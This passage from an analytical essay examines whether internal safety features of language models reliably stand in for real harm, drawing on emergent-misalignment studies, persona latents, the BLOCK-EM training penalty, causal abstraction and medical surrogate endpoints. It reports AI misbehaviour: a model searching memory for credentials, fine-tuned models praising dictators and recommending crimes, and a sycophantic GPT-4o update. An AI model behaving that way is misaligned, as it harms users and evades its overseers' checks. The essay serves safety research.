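The researcher attributes such failures to confounding in the examples. Suppose refusal depends only on the first coordinate of h, but the examples of refusal are also more formal, which affects the second coordinate. If the averages differ by 1 unit in the first coordinate and 3 in the second, the difference-of-means direction points mostly towards formality. Projecting out this direction changes an informal request's activations from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.3), which leaves nine tenths of the coordinate that causes refusal. Steering along the same direction still works, because adding a large enough multiple of it shifts the first coordinate enough to change the answer.

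To correct for this, the researcher removed the largest source of variation within each group of examples before computing the difference. In Gemma-2, projecting out the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 points. In 17 of 22 cases, at least one of the original and corrected directions suppressed the behaviour when projected out. A rule for choosing between them picked one that worked in all 17, but the researcher had set the rule's threshold on the same data. If projecting out a direction fails to suppress a behaviour, that doesn't prove the direction is irrelevant, because later layers can sometimes rebuild a signal lost at an earlier layer.

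The effect of steering can also depend on its strength. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Researchers steered the model along a feature that represents unsafe and risky code. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered it and used ordinary means instead. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering made the misaligned action more common and stronger steering made it rarer. A tester who tried only one strength could therefore conclude either that the feature promotes misconduct or that it prevents it.

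### Emergent misalignment

The most detailed evidence about closure inside a model comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training, known as fine-tuning, on about 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers to questions unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

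At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. It also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

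h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

For any token, almost all the z values are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers guess what a latent represents by reading the texts where its z value is highest.

The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million latents. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activity had increased most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting these latents from misaligned models improved the models' behavior. The strongest latent represents what Wang and colleagues call a toxic persona, and it was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity sometimes revealed misalignment before the model's sampled answers did.

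These latents therefore predict misalignment, produce it when added and suppress it when subtracted. Wang and colleagues chose the latents for their ability to steer, which partly explains the steering results, but the same ten latents worked in several models trained on different data.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis in four open models. About a fifth of their candidate latents could induce misalignment, while randomly chosen latents from the same pool almost never did. The strongest candidate raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. How much a latent's activity had grown during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered the model. A latent's ability to induce misalignment also did not predict its ability to suppress it, and in two of the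 models the best latent for inducing misalignment failed to restore good behaviour across all the training subjects. A developer who tests only whether adding a feature causes harm could therefore pick the wrong feature to remove.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the origin of these latents. The documents that activated the latents most strongly told stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. As with subliminal learning, the subject matter of the data was not enough to predict its effect.

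### Blocking 20 features during training

If a few latents carry misalignment, a developer might prevent it by stopping training from strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *BLOCK-EM*. They fine-tuned the model to give incorrect financial advice, which made 40% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with none before. They wanted the model to learn to give the bad advice without becoming misaligned in general. This is harder than an ordinary safety problem because the trained task is itself a kind of misbehaviour.

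They chose the latents in three stages, using a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 of the model's 32 layers:

1. Run the original and the misaligned model on 44 prompts, and keep the latents whose average activity rose or fell the most.
2. Steer the original model with each of these to see whether misalignment appears, and steer the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it goes away. Keep the latents that do both.
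3. Vary the dose for each remaining latent, and rank the latents by the largest effect they achieve without making too many answers incoherent.

This left 20 latents. Some had become more active during the harmful fine-tuning (call this group K⁺) and others less active (K⁻). Ustaomeroglu and Qu then trained the original model again, with a penalty added to the usual training loss:

total loss = training loss + λ × penalty

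The penalty compares each latent's activity z with its activity z⁰ in a frozen copy of the original model. It is the average, over the tokens of the training answers, of

sum over K⁺ of max(0, z − z⁰)² + sum over K⁻ of max(0, z⁰ − z)²

If a latent in K⁺ has a value of 2.0 in the original model and 2.5 in the new one, it adds 0.25 to the sum. If its value falls to 1.5, the latent adds nothing, because the penalty applies only to changes in the direction associated with misalignment.

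With λ at 1,000, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 40% to 21%. At 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 worked better, cutting the rate from 38% to 3% with hardly any added incoherence. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the same 20 latents, which were found using financial advice, while fine-tuning on six domains. At a λ of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained tasks fell by about 4%.

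Penalizing random latents, or latents chosen only because their activity had changed, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. Mixing up which latents belonged to K⁺ and which to K⁻ also made the penalty less effective. The questions used to measure misalignment differed from those used to choose the latents. These results are strong evidence that the 20 latents help cause emergent misalignment. The method also worked in two smaller models once Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found latents for each.

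### Why misalignment returned

All these results came from a single epoch, one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training with the penalty in place, misalignment gradually came back, even at high values of λ. They considered three explanations, which could all be true at once.

One possible explanation is that the latents changed their meaning. The penalty treats each latent as a fixed direction, but the model might start using that direction for something else and represent misalignment in another way. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this unlikely to be the main cause. They point to earlier studies in which latents kept their function when a base model was trained to follow instructions, and they found that the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations accurately throughout the longer training. This evidence is thin, because an autoencoder can reconstruct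 activations accurately even if later layers have begun to respond to them differently. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the same feature often affected behaviour differently at different points in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. This seriously hindered its researchers' attempts to trace changes in behaviour to changes in particular features. Mythos Preview is a different model and had much more extensive training, but the finding shows that developers can't assume that features will remain stable.

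Another explanation is that the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not directly affect, learned to produce misaligned answers from activations that look harmless at layer 20. To test this, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers and repeated the long training. Misalignment still returned, so changes in the later layers are not necessary for it, though such changes might still contribute when those layers are not frozen.

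The remaining explanation is that the 20 latents do not cover every way layer 20 can represent misalignment, and training led the model to use another. Ustaomeroglu and Qu favour this explanation, partly because of an experiment with activation patching, which copies activations from one model run into another. They copied activations from the original model into the model whose misalignment had returned. Replacing only the layer 20 state for each generated token eliminated the misalignment without making the answers less coherent. In a separate experiment on the prompt tokens, patching earlier layers reduced misalignment much more than patching later ones. The harmful signal is therefore already present by layer 20.

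They then repeated the three-stage search on this model and found new latents at layer 20 that could also steer misalignment. When they penalized the old and new latents together from the start of a long training run, misalignment stayed lower than before.

These results rule out a purely downstream cause, but they separate the other two explanations less clearly. If the old latents had changed their meaning, the signal would still pass through layer 20, a new search would still find different latents, and penalizing those would still help. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could steer the retrained model with the original 20 latents. If those latents still induced and repaired misalignment as strongly as before, a change of meaning would be a poor explanation.

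### Causes that do not form a closed set

If a developer had listed the 20 latents as the safety features S, the return of misalignment would be evidence against closure. The rate of misaligned answers rose as training changed the rest of the model, even though the penalty kept pushing the latents back towards their original values. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that the latents were causes, since a latent only has to affect the behaviour to be a cause. But S is closed only if nothing outside S affects the behaviour, and the newly found latents do.

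The result also counts against the weaker claim that misalignment stays below some limit while the features stay in a safe range. The one-sided penalty was designed to keep the latents in such a range, but misalignment returned anyway. A developer who measured misalignment after one epoch would have seen a reduction of more than 90% and could easily have wrongly concluded that misalignment would stay low.

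BLOCK-EM has two weaknesses as a test of closure. Its penalty discouraged changes in the latents but did not prevent them, so the latents may have moved a little. The penalty also applied only to the training answers, so a latent could stay at its original level there and still rise on the unrelated questions used to measure misalignment. A stricter test would fix the latents' values on those questions too. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole result, because steering with the newly discovered latents is a separate way to change the behaviour.

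The pressure came from the training task, because a model that is willing to give bad advice in general learns to give bad financial advice more easily. Training therefore reinforces any internal route to that willingness, but the penalty blocks only the routes the developer has listed. Adding the new latents to the list blocks some more, and the developer can repeat the search, but each round finds only the routes that training has used so far.

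### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf attempted a more thorough removal in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions found before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from what the model had been told about the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf reduced these differences to a subspace, a set of four directions out of a possible 5,120. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces.

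Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while projecting the shared subspace out of the activations at every step. This reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% without the projection to 0%. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the share at 27.5%. Nadaf also ran the opposite experiment, adding the subspace to the original model. As the strength of the addition increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while a random vector of the same size had no effect at any strength.

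The subspace is therefore enough to produce misalignment in this model, and the model did not become misaligned without it. Unlike the penalty on 20 latents, the projection still prevented misalignment after a second epoch. But the model also failed to learn its training task. Its score for giving the intended bad advice fell from 0.902 to zero, although Nadaf had set a limit of 0.05 on the drop in advance. The projection may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character, including the one the training data called for. In BLOCK-EM the model did learn to give the bad advice, so training could reinforce that behavior through other routes. It is unclear whether the model in Nadaf's experiment ever gave enough bad advice for training to reinforce.

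The random control was also not fully matched. It had the same number of dimensions but probably accounted for a smaller share of the model's activity, so removing it may have disturbed the model less. All of the measurements come from one model and one fine-tuning method.

When and how Nadaf removed the subspace made a large difference:

| What Nadaf did | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|
| Projected it out of the activations during fine-tuning | 27.7% fell to 0.0% |
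| Kept weight updates from moving along it during fine-tuning | 26.7% before, 26.6% after |
| Projected it out of the activations after fine-tuning | About a third of the misalignment disappeared |
| Edited it out of the finished weights | The same dose as before still brought misalignment back |

"Remove the persona subspace" is an incomplete instruction, like "set total cholesterol to 200". Nadaf also cites a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a smaller model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning and found that misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the feature being pushed below zero.

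The experiment after fine-tuning bears most directly on closure. With the subspace projected out, the fine-tuned model still gave misaligned answers about two thirds as often as before, whereas the original model gave none. Unless later layers rebuilt the missing signal, the two models must also differ outside the subspace in a way that affects their answers. Nadaf leaves open whether the remaining misalignment arises through other pathways or the projection was too weak at that stage.

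*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) revises the earlier claim that a single direction mediates refusal.

### Causal abstraction

Each experiment so far has concerned one feature or a small group. A researcher may want to support the larger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm and that certain features are the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction is the theory of when such a claim is true. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this theory to describe activation patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and several other methods in a common language.

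Roughly, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as changing the matching feature in the network. For example, adding 27 and 64 carries a one from the ones column and gives 91, while adding 18 and 11 carries nothing and gives 29. If a model stores the carry as a feature, a researcher can copy that feature from the second sum into the first and leave everything else unchanged. The algorithm then predicts 81, because the tens column no longer receives the extra one. This experiment is called an interchange intervention, and its accuracy is the share of pairs of inputs for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

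This experiment comes closer to testing closure than steering does. The researcher gives the feature a definite value and varies the sum that includes it. If the list of variables is complete, the result depends only on their values, regardless of how the model came to represent them. High accuracy supports this only for the inputs the researcher tried, not for other inputs or later versions of the model.

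The feature is hard to find because a network rarely stores the carry in one neuron. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, which rewrites the activations in new coordinates and assigns one coordinate to the carry. They swap that coordinate and convert the result back into ordinary activations. Most studies allow only rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

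Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction on the map, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. The main assumptions are fairly weak, for example that different inputs produce different activations. When this holds, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the activations, compute the variable and place the result in a coordinate. The swap then succeeds because of the map's computation, whether or not the network performs a similar one.

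Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using language models whose weights were still random and which had therefore learned nothing. On one task, working out who receives something in a sentence about two people, these models reached 100% accuracy in the interchange test when the map was flexible. Allowing only linear maps would avoid the problem, but there is growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

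For a safety claim, choosing the map after seeing which one passes is like choosing S to fit the result. The map can make an incomplete list of features look complete by encoding the missing information in one of them, as happened when the danger rating contained session length in its thirtieth decimal place.

### What a good abstraction has to predict

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But such a match explains little. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried and after further training.

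Its example is a child who has to decide whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child has learned a general algorithm for comparing pairs, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces. A map fitted to shapes and faces can pass every test on them and still be useless for arrows. The reply cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's answers to new versions of a task. It gives no exact rule for which maps to allow, and suggests the answer will depend on the kind of system and the task.

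This answer deals with contrived maps only if someone tests the predictions. The requirement that an abstraction survive further training is also hard to meet. The 20 latents in BLOCK-EM met it for new questions and new training subjects, but not for more epochs of training.

A later result weakens the case for relying on linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, prove that even a linear map can create a feature that the model doesn't use. All it needs is one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another, unrelated direction that changes the output, provided the inputs are well enough separated. Suppose one coordinate, g, records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no effect on anything, while another, n, determines whether the verb is singular or plural. For a sentence about a man, both are −1, and the verb is singular. Now let a map use the coordinates

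u = g and v = n − g

If a researcher swaps in u = +1 from a sentence about a woman and leaves v at 0, converting back gives n = +1, so the verb becomes plural. The map, not the model, creates this apparent link between gender and the choice of "is" or "are".

Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a map slightly more flexible than a rotation could control the carry in two-digit addition. When they projected out the two dimensions it used, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. The supposed carry feature could therefore steer the answer, but the model added almost as well without it. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, so the small drop is strong but not conclusive evidence that the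 model doesn't use the feature.

Researchers had disputed this kind of result before. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described swaps that worked through a direction with no effect on the output, and called them illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may lie partly along such a direction, so its involvement does not prove that the swap is an illusion. Sutter and colleagues accept that a map may use such directions. They object to joining two directions that the model treats as unrelated, because the interchange test would then approve any pair that met their conditions.

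Researchers have proposed looking at the geometry as well as the accuracy. They moved the activations to many points in the two dimensions a map had found and recorded how the output changed at each point. For the false features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For a genuine feature, which makes a verb agree with a singular or plural subject, the two directions could be aligned, and the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

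## Evidence from outcomes in medicine and in deployed AI

The experiments on internal features measured how models answer test questions, which is only a stand-in for harm to people. Medical researchers have used stand-ins for decades, because a trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years. They often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and call it a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint can replace the outcome that patients care about only if the treatment's whole effect on that outcome passes through it. A developer makes a similar claim about a list of safety features.

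### The Prentice criterion

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To make this definition checkable, Prentice required the outcome to be independent of the treatment given the surrogate. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, then

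P(y | s, t) = P(y | s)

This is screening off, with the treatment as the remaining variable. When it holds, the chance of the outcome under treatment t is

P(y | t) = sum over s of P(s | t) P(y | s)

The treatment appears only in P(s | t), so a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged also leaves the outcome unchanged. The reverse holds only if the surrogate predicts the outcome and the treatment's effects on the surrogate do not cancel out in the average risk.

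To check the criterion, researchers need outcome data for every treatment in the comparison, and once they have those data, they no longer need the surrogate for that comparison. Data on older treatments are only a partial substitute, because a surrogate can be valid for some treatments and not for others. In one of Prentice's examples, a measure based on blood pressure might work for comparing two blood pressure drugs but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

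Researchers also tend to treat a failure to reject the criterion as proof of it. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* tested whether treatment still affected five-year survival after accounting for whether the cancer had returned or the patient had died within two or three years. All the p-values were above 0.10, so the paper reported that the criterion was satisfied, but a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

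A surrogate can also fail because of how it is defined. Prentice discusses a plan to compare breast cancer screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The category "advanced" must be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women inside it have the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the category makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. A developer deciding which requests to rate as "dangerous" faces the same trade-off.

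Finally, the criterion does not account for common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that comparing patients with the same surrogate value is not the same as controlling the surrogate by experiment. Prentice thought that researchers would usually need biological arguments as well as data, and was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates. One reason was a large prevention trial that improved patients' blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

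### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists had a plausible argument for treating premature heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with many of these extra beats were more likely to die, and *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that this was true regardless of how well their hearts pumped. Two approved drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats, but nobody knew whether this prevented deaths. The drugs' manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them by April 1989.

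The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) describes two phases. In the first, doctors tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on 2,309 patients, used a portable heart monitor to check whether the extra beats were suppressed, and found an effective drug for each of 1,727 patients (75%). In the second, the investigators randomly assigned these patients to the active drug or a placebo. Everyone who got an active drug in the second phase had therefore already shown the desired change in the surrogate.

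After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. The final count was:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
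| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The most detailed explanation comes from Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*. They added up the sudden deaths and the non-fatal events probably caused by ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply to the heart muscle. The non-fatal events were new heart attacks and new or worsening chest pain. The totals were almost identical, at 131 in the treated group and 129 in the placebo group, but 55 of the events in the treated group were fatal, compared with 17 in the placebo group. The drugs may therefore have made attacks fatal that patients would otherwise have survived. Counting premature beats on an ordinary day does not show how the heart will respond to such an attack. This explanation came from a later analysis of the trial's data, so it is less certain than the excess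 of deaths itself.

The same change in the surrogate also had different consequences in different patients. Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues, in *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, divided the patients by whether their heart attack had left a Q wave, a lasting mark on the electrocardiogram. The study drugs suppressed premature beats about equally often in both groups. But they raised the rate of death and cardiac arrest from 4.6% to 7.8% among patients with a Q wave, and from 1.0% to 8.7% among those without one. The 1.0% probably represents only about two patients, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain.

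In CAST and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, the risk was still 34% lower. Easy suppression was a sign of a lower-risk patient, so a doctor comparing the two groups in ordinary practice could easily have credited the drug with the lower risk.

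### The surrogate paradox

If Greenberg and colleagues are right, the drugs affected survival by a route that bypassed premature beats. But even without such a route, a treatment can make the outcome worse on average although it improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate would help patients on average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes this surrogate paradox.

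Suppose a drug affects survival only through heart rhythm, and there are two types of patient that doctors can't tell apart:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 30% | 70% |
| Regular rhythm without the drug | 100% | 0% |
| Regular rhythm with the drug | 80% | 100% |
| Survival if rhythm is regular | 100% | 100% |
| Survival if rhythm is irregular | 0% | 100% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular rhythm from 30% to 94%. A regular rhythm also improves survival, which would be 100% if everyone had one and 70% if nobody did. But the drug lowers survival from 100% to 94%. It corrects the rhythm of type B patients, who would have survived anyway, and disturbs the rhythm of a fifth of type A patients, who die as a result.

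Patient type is a hidden confounder that affects both rhythm and survival. Without this confounding, the drug's effect on survival would be the product of the other two effects, 64% × 30%, or a gain of about 19 percentage points. Assigning the drug at random doesn't prevent the paradox, because rhythm still depends on patient type. If rhythm were causally closed, patient type would make no difference to survival among patients with the same rhythm, and the paradox could not occur in this example.

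Yin and colleagues prove that researchers can sometimes rule out the paradox from data on the surrogate in a new trial and on both variables under the old treatment. They assume that the treatment acts only through the surrogate and that an earlier study has established how much the surrogate affects survival. It is not enough for that effect to be positive. One sufficient condition is that it exceeds

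P(irregular rhythm | drug) + P(regular rhythm and survival | no drug)

In the example this threshold is 6% + 30% = 36%, and the effect is only 30 points, so the researchers can't rule out the paradox. An alternative threshold in the paper is higher here, at 60%.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists another set of conditions that rule out the paradox. One of them requires treated patients to do better than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The example violates this condition because, among patients with an irregular rhythm, every untreated patient survives and every treated patient dies. Checking the condition requires measuring outcomes under the new treatment, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

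A safeguard for an AI system could have the same effect. It might lower a deception feature's activity in the many sessions where that activity is harmless, but raise it in the few where the activity leads to harm. The harm rate would then rise even though the feature's average activity fell.

### Validating a surrogate across many trials

Regulators in many countries approve blood pressure drugs because they lower blood pressure, without waiting for evidence about strokes or deaths. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, cite blood pressure as a validated surrogate for drugs of this kind. To validate a surrogate, researchers collect completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, then check how well the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome across those trials.

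A surrogate can predict the outcome in individual patients even if a treatment's effect on the surrogate doesn't predict its effect on the outcome. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than patients whose tumours don't, but they might have lived longer anyway. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Across the trials, the correlation between the effect on tumour shrinkage and the effect on survival was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). For the effect on the time until the disease worsened or the patient died, the correlation with the effect on survival was 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81). Squared, these correlations mean that the effect on tumour shrinkage accounted for about a third of the variation in survival effects between trials, and the effect on time to worsening or death accounted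 for less than a fifth.

Even a surrogate that passes this test is valid only for the drugs or drug classes in the trials. DeMets and colleagues warn that results may not carry over to another drug in the same class if it has side effects of its own. They recommend that drug approval trials measure how patients feel, function or survive unless researchers have properly validated the surrogate. Newer work tries to define how far a surrogate can be trusted beyond the original trials. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), for example, examines whether a surrogate still correctly indicates the direction of the treatment's effect on the outcome across an entire specified set of possible populations.

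A developer could apply the same method to past updates of a model. For each update, the developer would record how the safety features and the rate of harm in deployment changed, then check whether the first change predicts the second. This resembles the search for invariance across settings, but it compares changes instead of levels. The developer would need harm counts after every release and enough updates to estimate a correlation. A feature that predicted harm through 20 changes to the training data might no longer predict it after the developer introduced a new kind of safeguard.

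### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company considered this a safety concern because it could harm users' mental health and lead to emotional over-reliance.

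Before the release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In A/B tests, which gave it to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about topics such as suicide and health.

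No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The company's hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results, and it released the update.

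The testers' impressions, a remaining variable, predicted the outcome when the official measures did not. The measures therefore failed to screen off sycophancy, and a developer would have been wrong to treat good scores on them as sufficient. OpenAI's account gives no injury rates, so it doesn't show how much harm the update caused. The company also reconstructed the events itself, after the fact.

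The A/B tests were also weak because they judged the update by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the model's training rewards. Training on a measure tends to improve it whether or not the behaviour it is meant to track improves. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but testing them separately could not have revealed a problem caused by combining them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

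By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then announced several changes to its release process:

- Evaluations would cover sycophancy, and problems with behaviour such as deception, unreliability or personality could block a release.
- Testers' judgements would count for more, even when A/B tests looked good.
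- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- Announcements of updates would include known limitations.

The new evaluations add one feature to the list to address the failure that already occurred. Giving more weight to testers and volunteers is a broader remedy, because they may notice problems nobody has thought to measure.

### Harm while every feature is in its safe range

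Records of individual cases allow a more precise test than the history of one release. Suppose a developer makes the one-sided claim that the chance of harm is at most δ whenever every feature is in its safe range. If δ is zero, one confirmed case of harm with every feature in its safe range refutes the claim. If δ is positive, the developer has to compare the number of such cases with the number the claim allows.

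If δ = 0.1%, the claim implies an average of at most 10 harmful sessions per 10,000 in the safe range. If 25 occur, the claim is very doubtful, because the chance of seeing 25 or more when the average is 10 is about one in 20,000. The developer can run this test without random assignment, because the ceiling applies to any mix of conditions, regardless of confounding.

A few cases can also refute the claim when they share a condition. Three harmful sessions in 10,000 are well within the limit. But if all three are among 100 sessions that used a payment tool, the average allowed under the claim is only 0.1 harmful sessions in that group, and the chance of three or more is about 0.015%. The developer should name such groups before looking at the data, because a search of 1,000 separate groups of this size could have about a 14% chance of finding one with three cases even if the claim is true.

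The claim about the recorded rating fails even if, as developers may object, a classifier rated a harmful session wrongly. Developers base their decisions on the recorded rating.

### What an absence of harm shows

Suppose n independent sessions in the safe range all end without harm. If the chance of harm in each is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

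(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 sessions without harm, the developer's upper limit on the harm rate is about 0.1%.

That limit applies to the mix of sessions that occurred. If 150 of the 3,000 sessions were long, the limit for long sessions is 3/150, or 2%. If 30 sessions used a payment tool, the limit for sessions that use it is about 10%. The data give no limit for a tool that the developer adds next month.

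The sessions must also be independent. If 300 people account for the 3,000 sessions and harm depends entirely on the person, the developer has observed only 300 independent cases, and the limit is 1%. Several copies of an agent working on the same task with the same information may count as little more than one case.

Evidence of harm is also limited to the conditions studied. CAST enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have often wrongly applied the trial's result to people with other kinds of heart disease. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes flecainide as having a good safety profile in patients whose arrhythmia starts above the ventricles, provided they have no detectable structural heart disease and their blood level of the drug stays within the recommended range.

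### Harm that nobody reports or records

The rule of three assumes that the developer would have learned of any harm. If only a share r of harmful sessions leads to a report, the chance of a reported harm in each session is rp, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (rn)

If only one in ten harms is reported, the upper limit on the harm rate after 3,000 sessions with no reports rises from 0.1% to 1%. If the developer has no idea what fraction of harms is reported, an absence of reports sets no useful limit.

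Reports are especially unreliable when the harm looks like something that would have happened anyway. At the death rates in CAST, a doctor with 20 such patients on encainide or flecainide would expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months, compared with 0.6 on placebo. Nobody could notice that difference in a single practice, since heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly without any drug. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) notes that the drug companies' data on more than 3,000 patients gave no indication of this danger either. CAST found it with about 730 patients on the drugs because it had a randomly assigned comparison group. The paper also suggests that the mechanism may be peculiar to the kind of patients in CAST, so differences between patients may partly explain why the companies' data didn't show the danger.

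People may also fail to report harm because they like what is happening to them. When a sycophantic model encourages a user's bad decision, the user may give the response a thumbs-up. In that case, r is low for exactly the harm the developer wants to detect, and collecting more ratings would not help.

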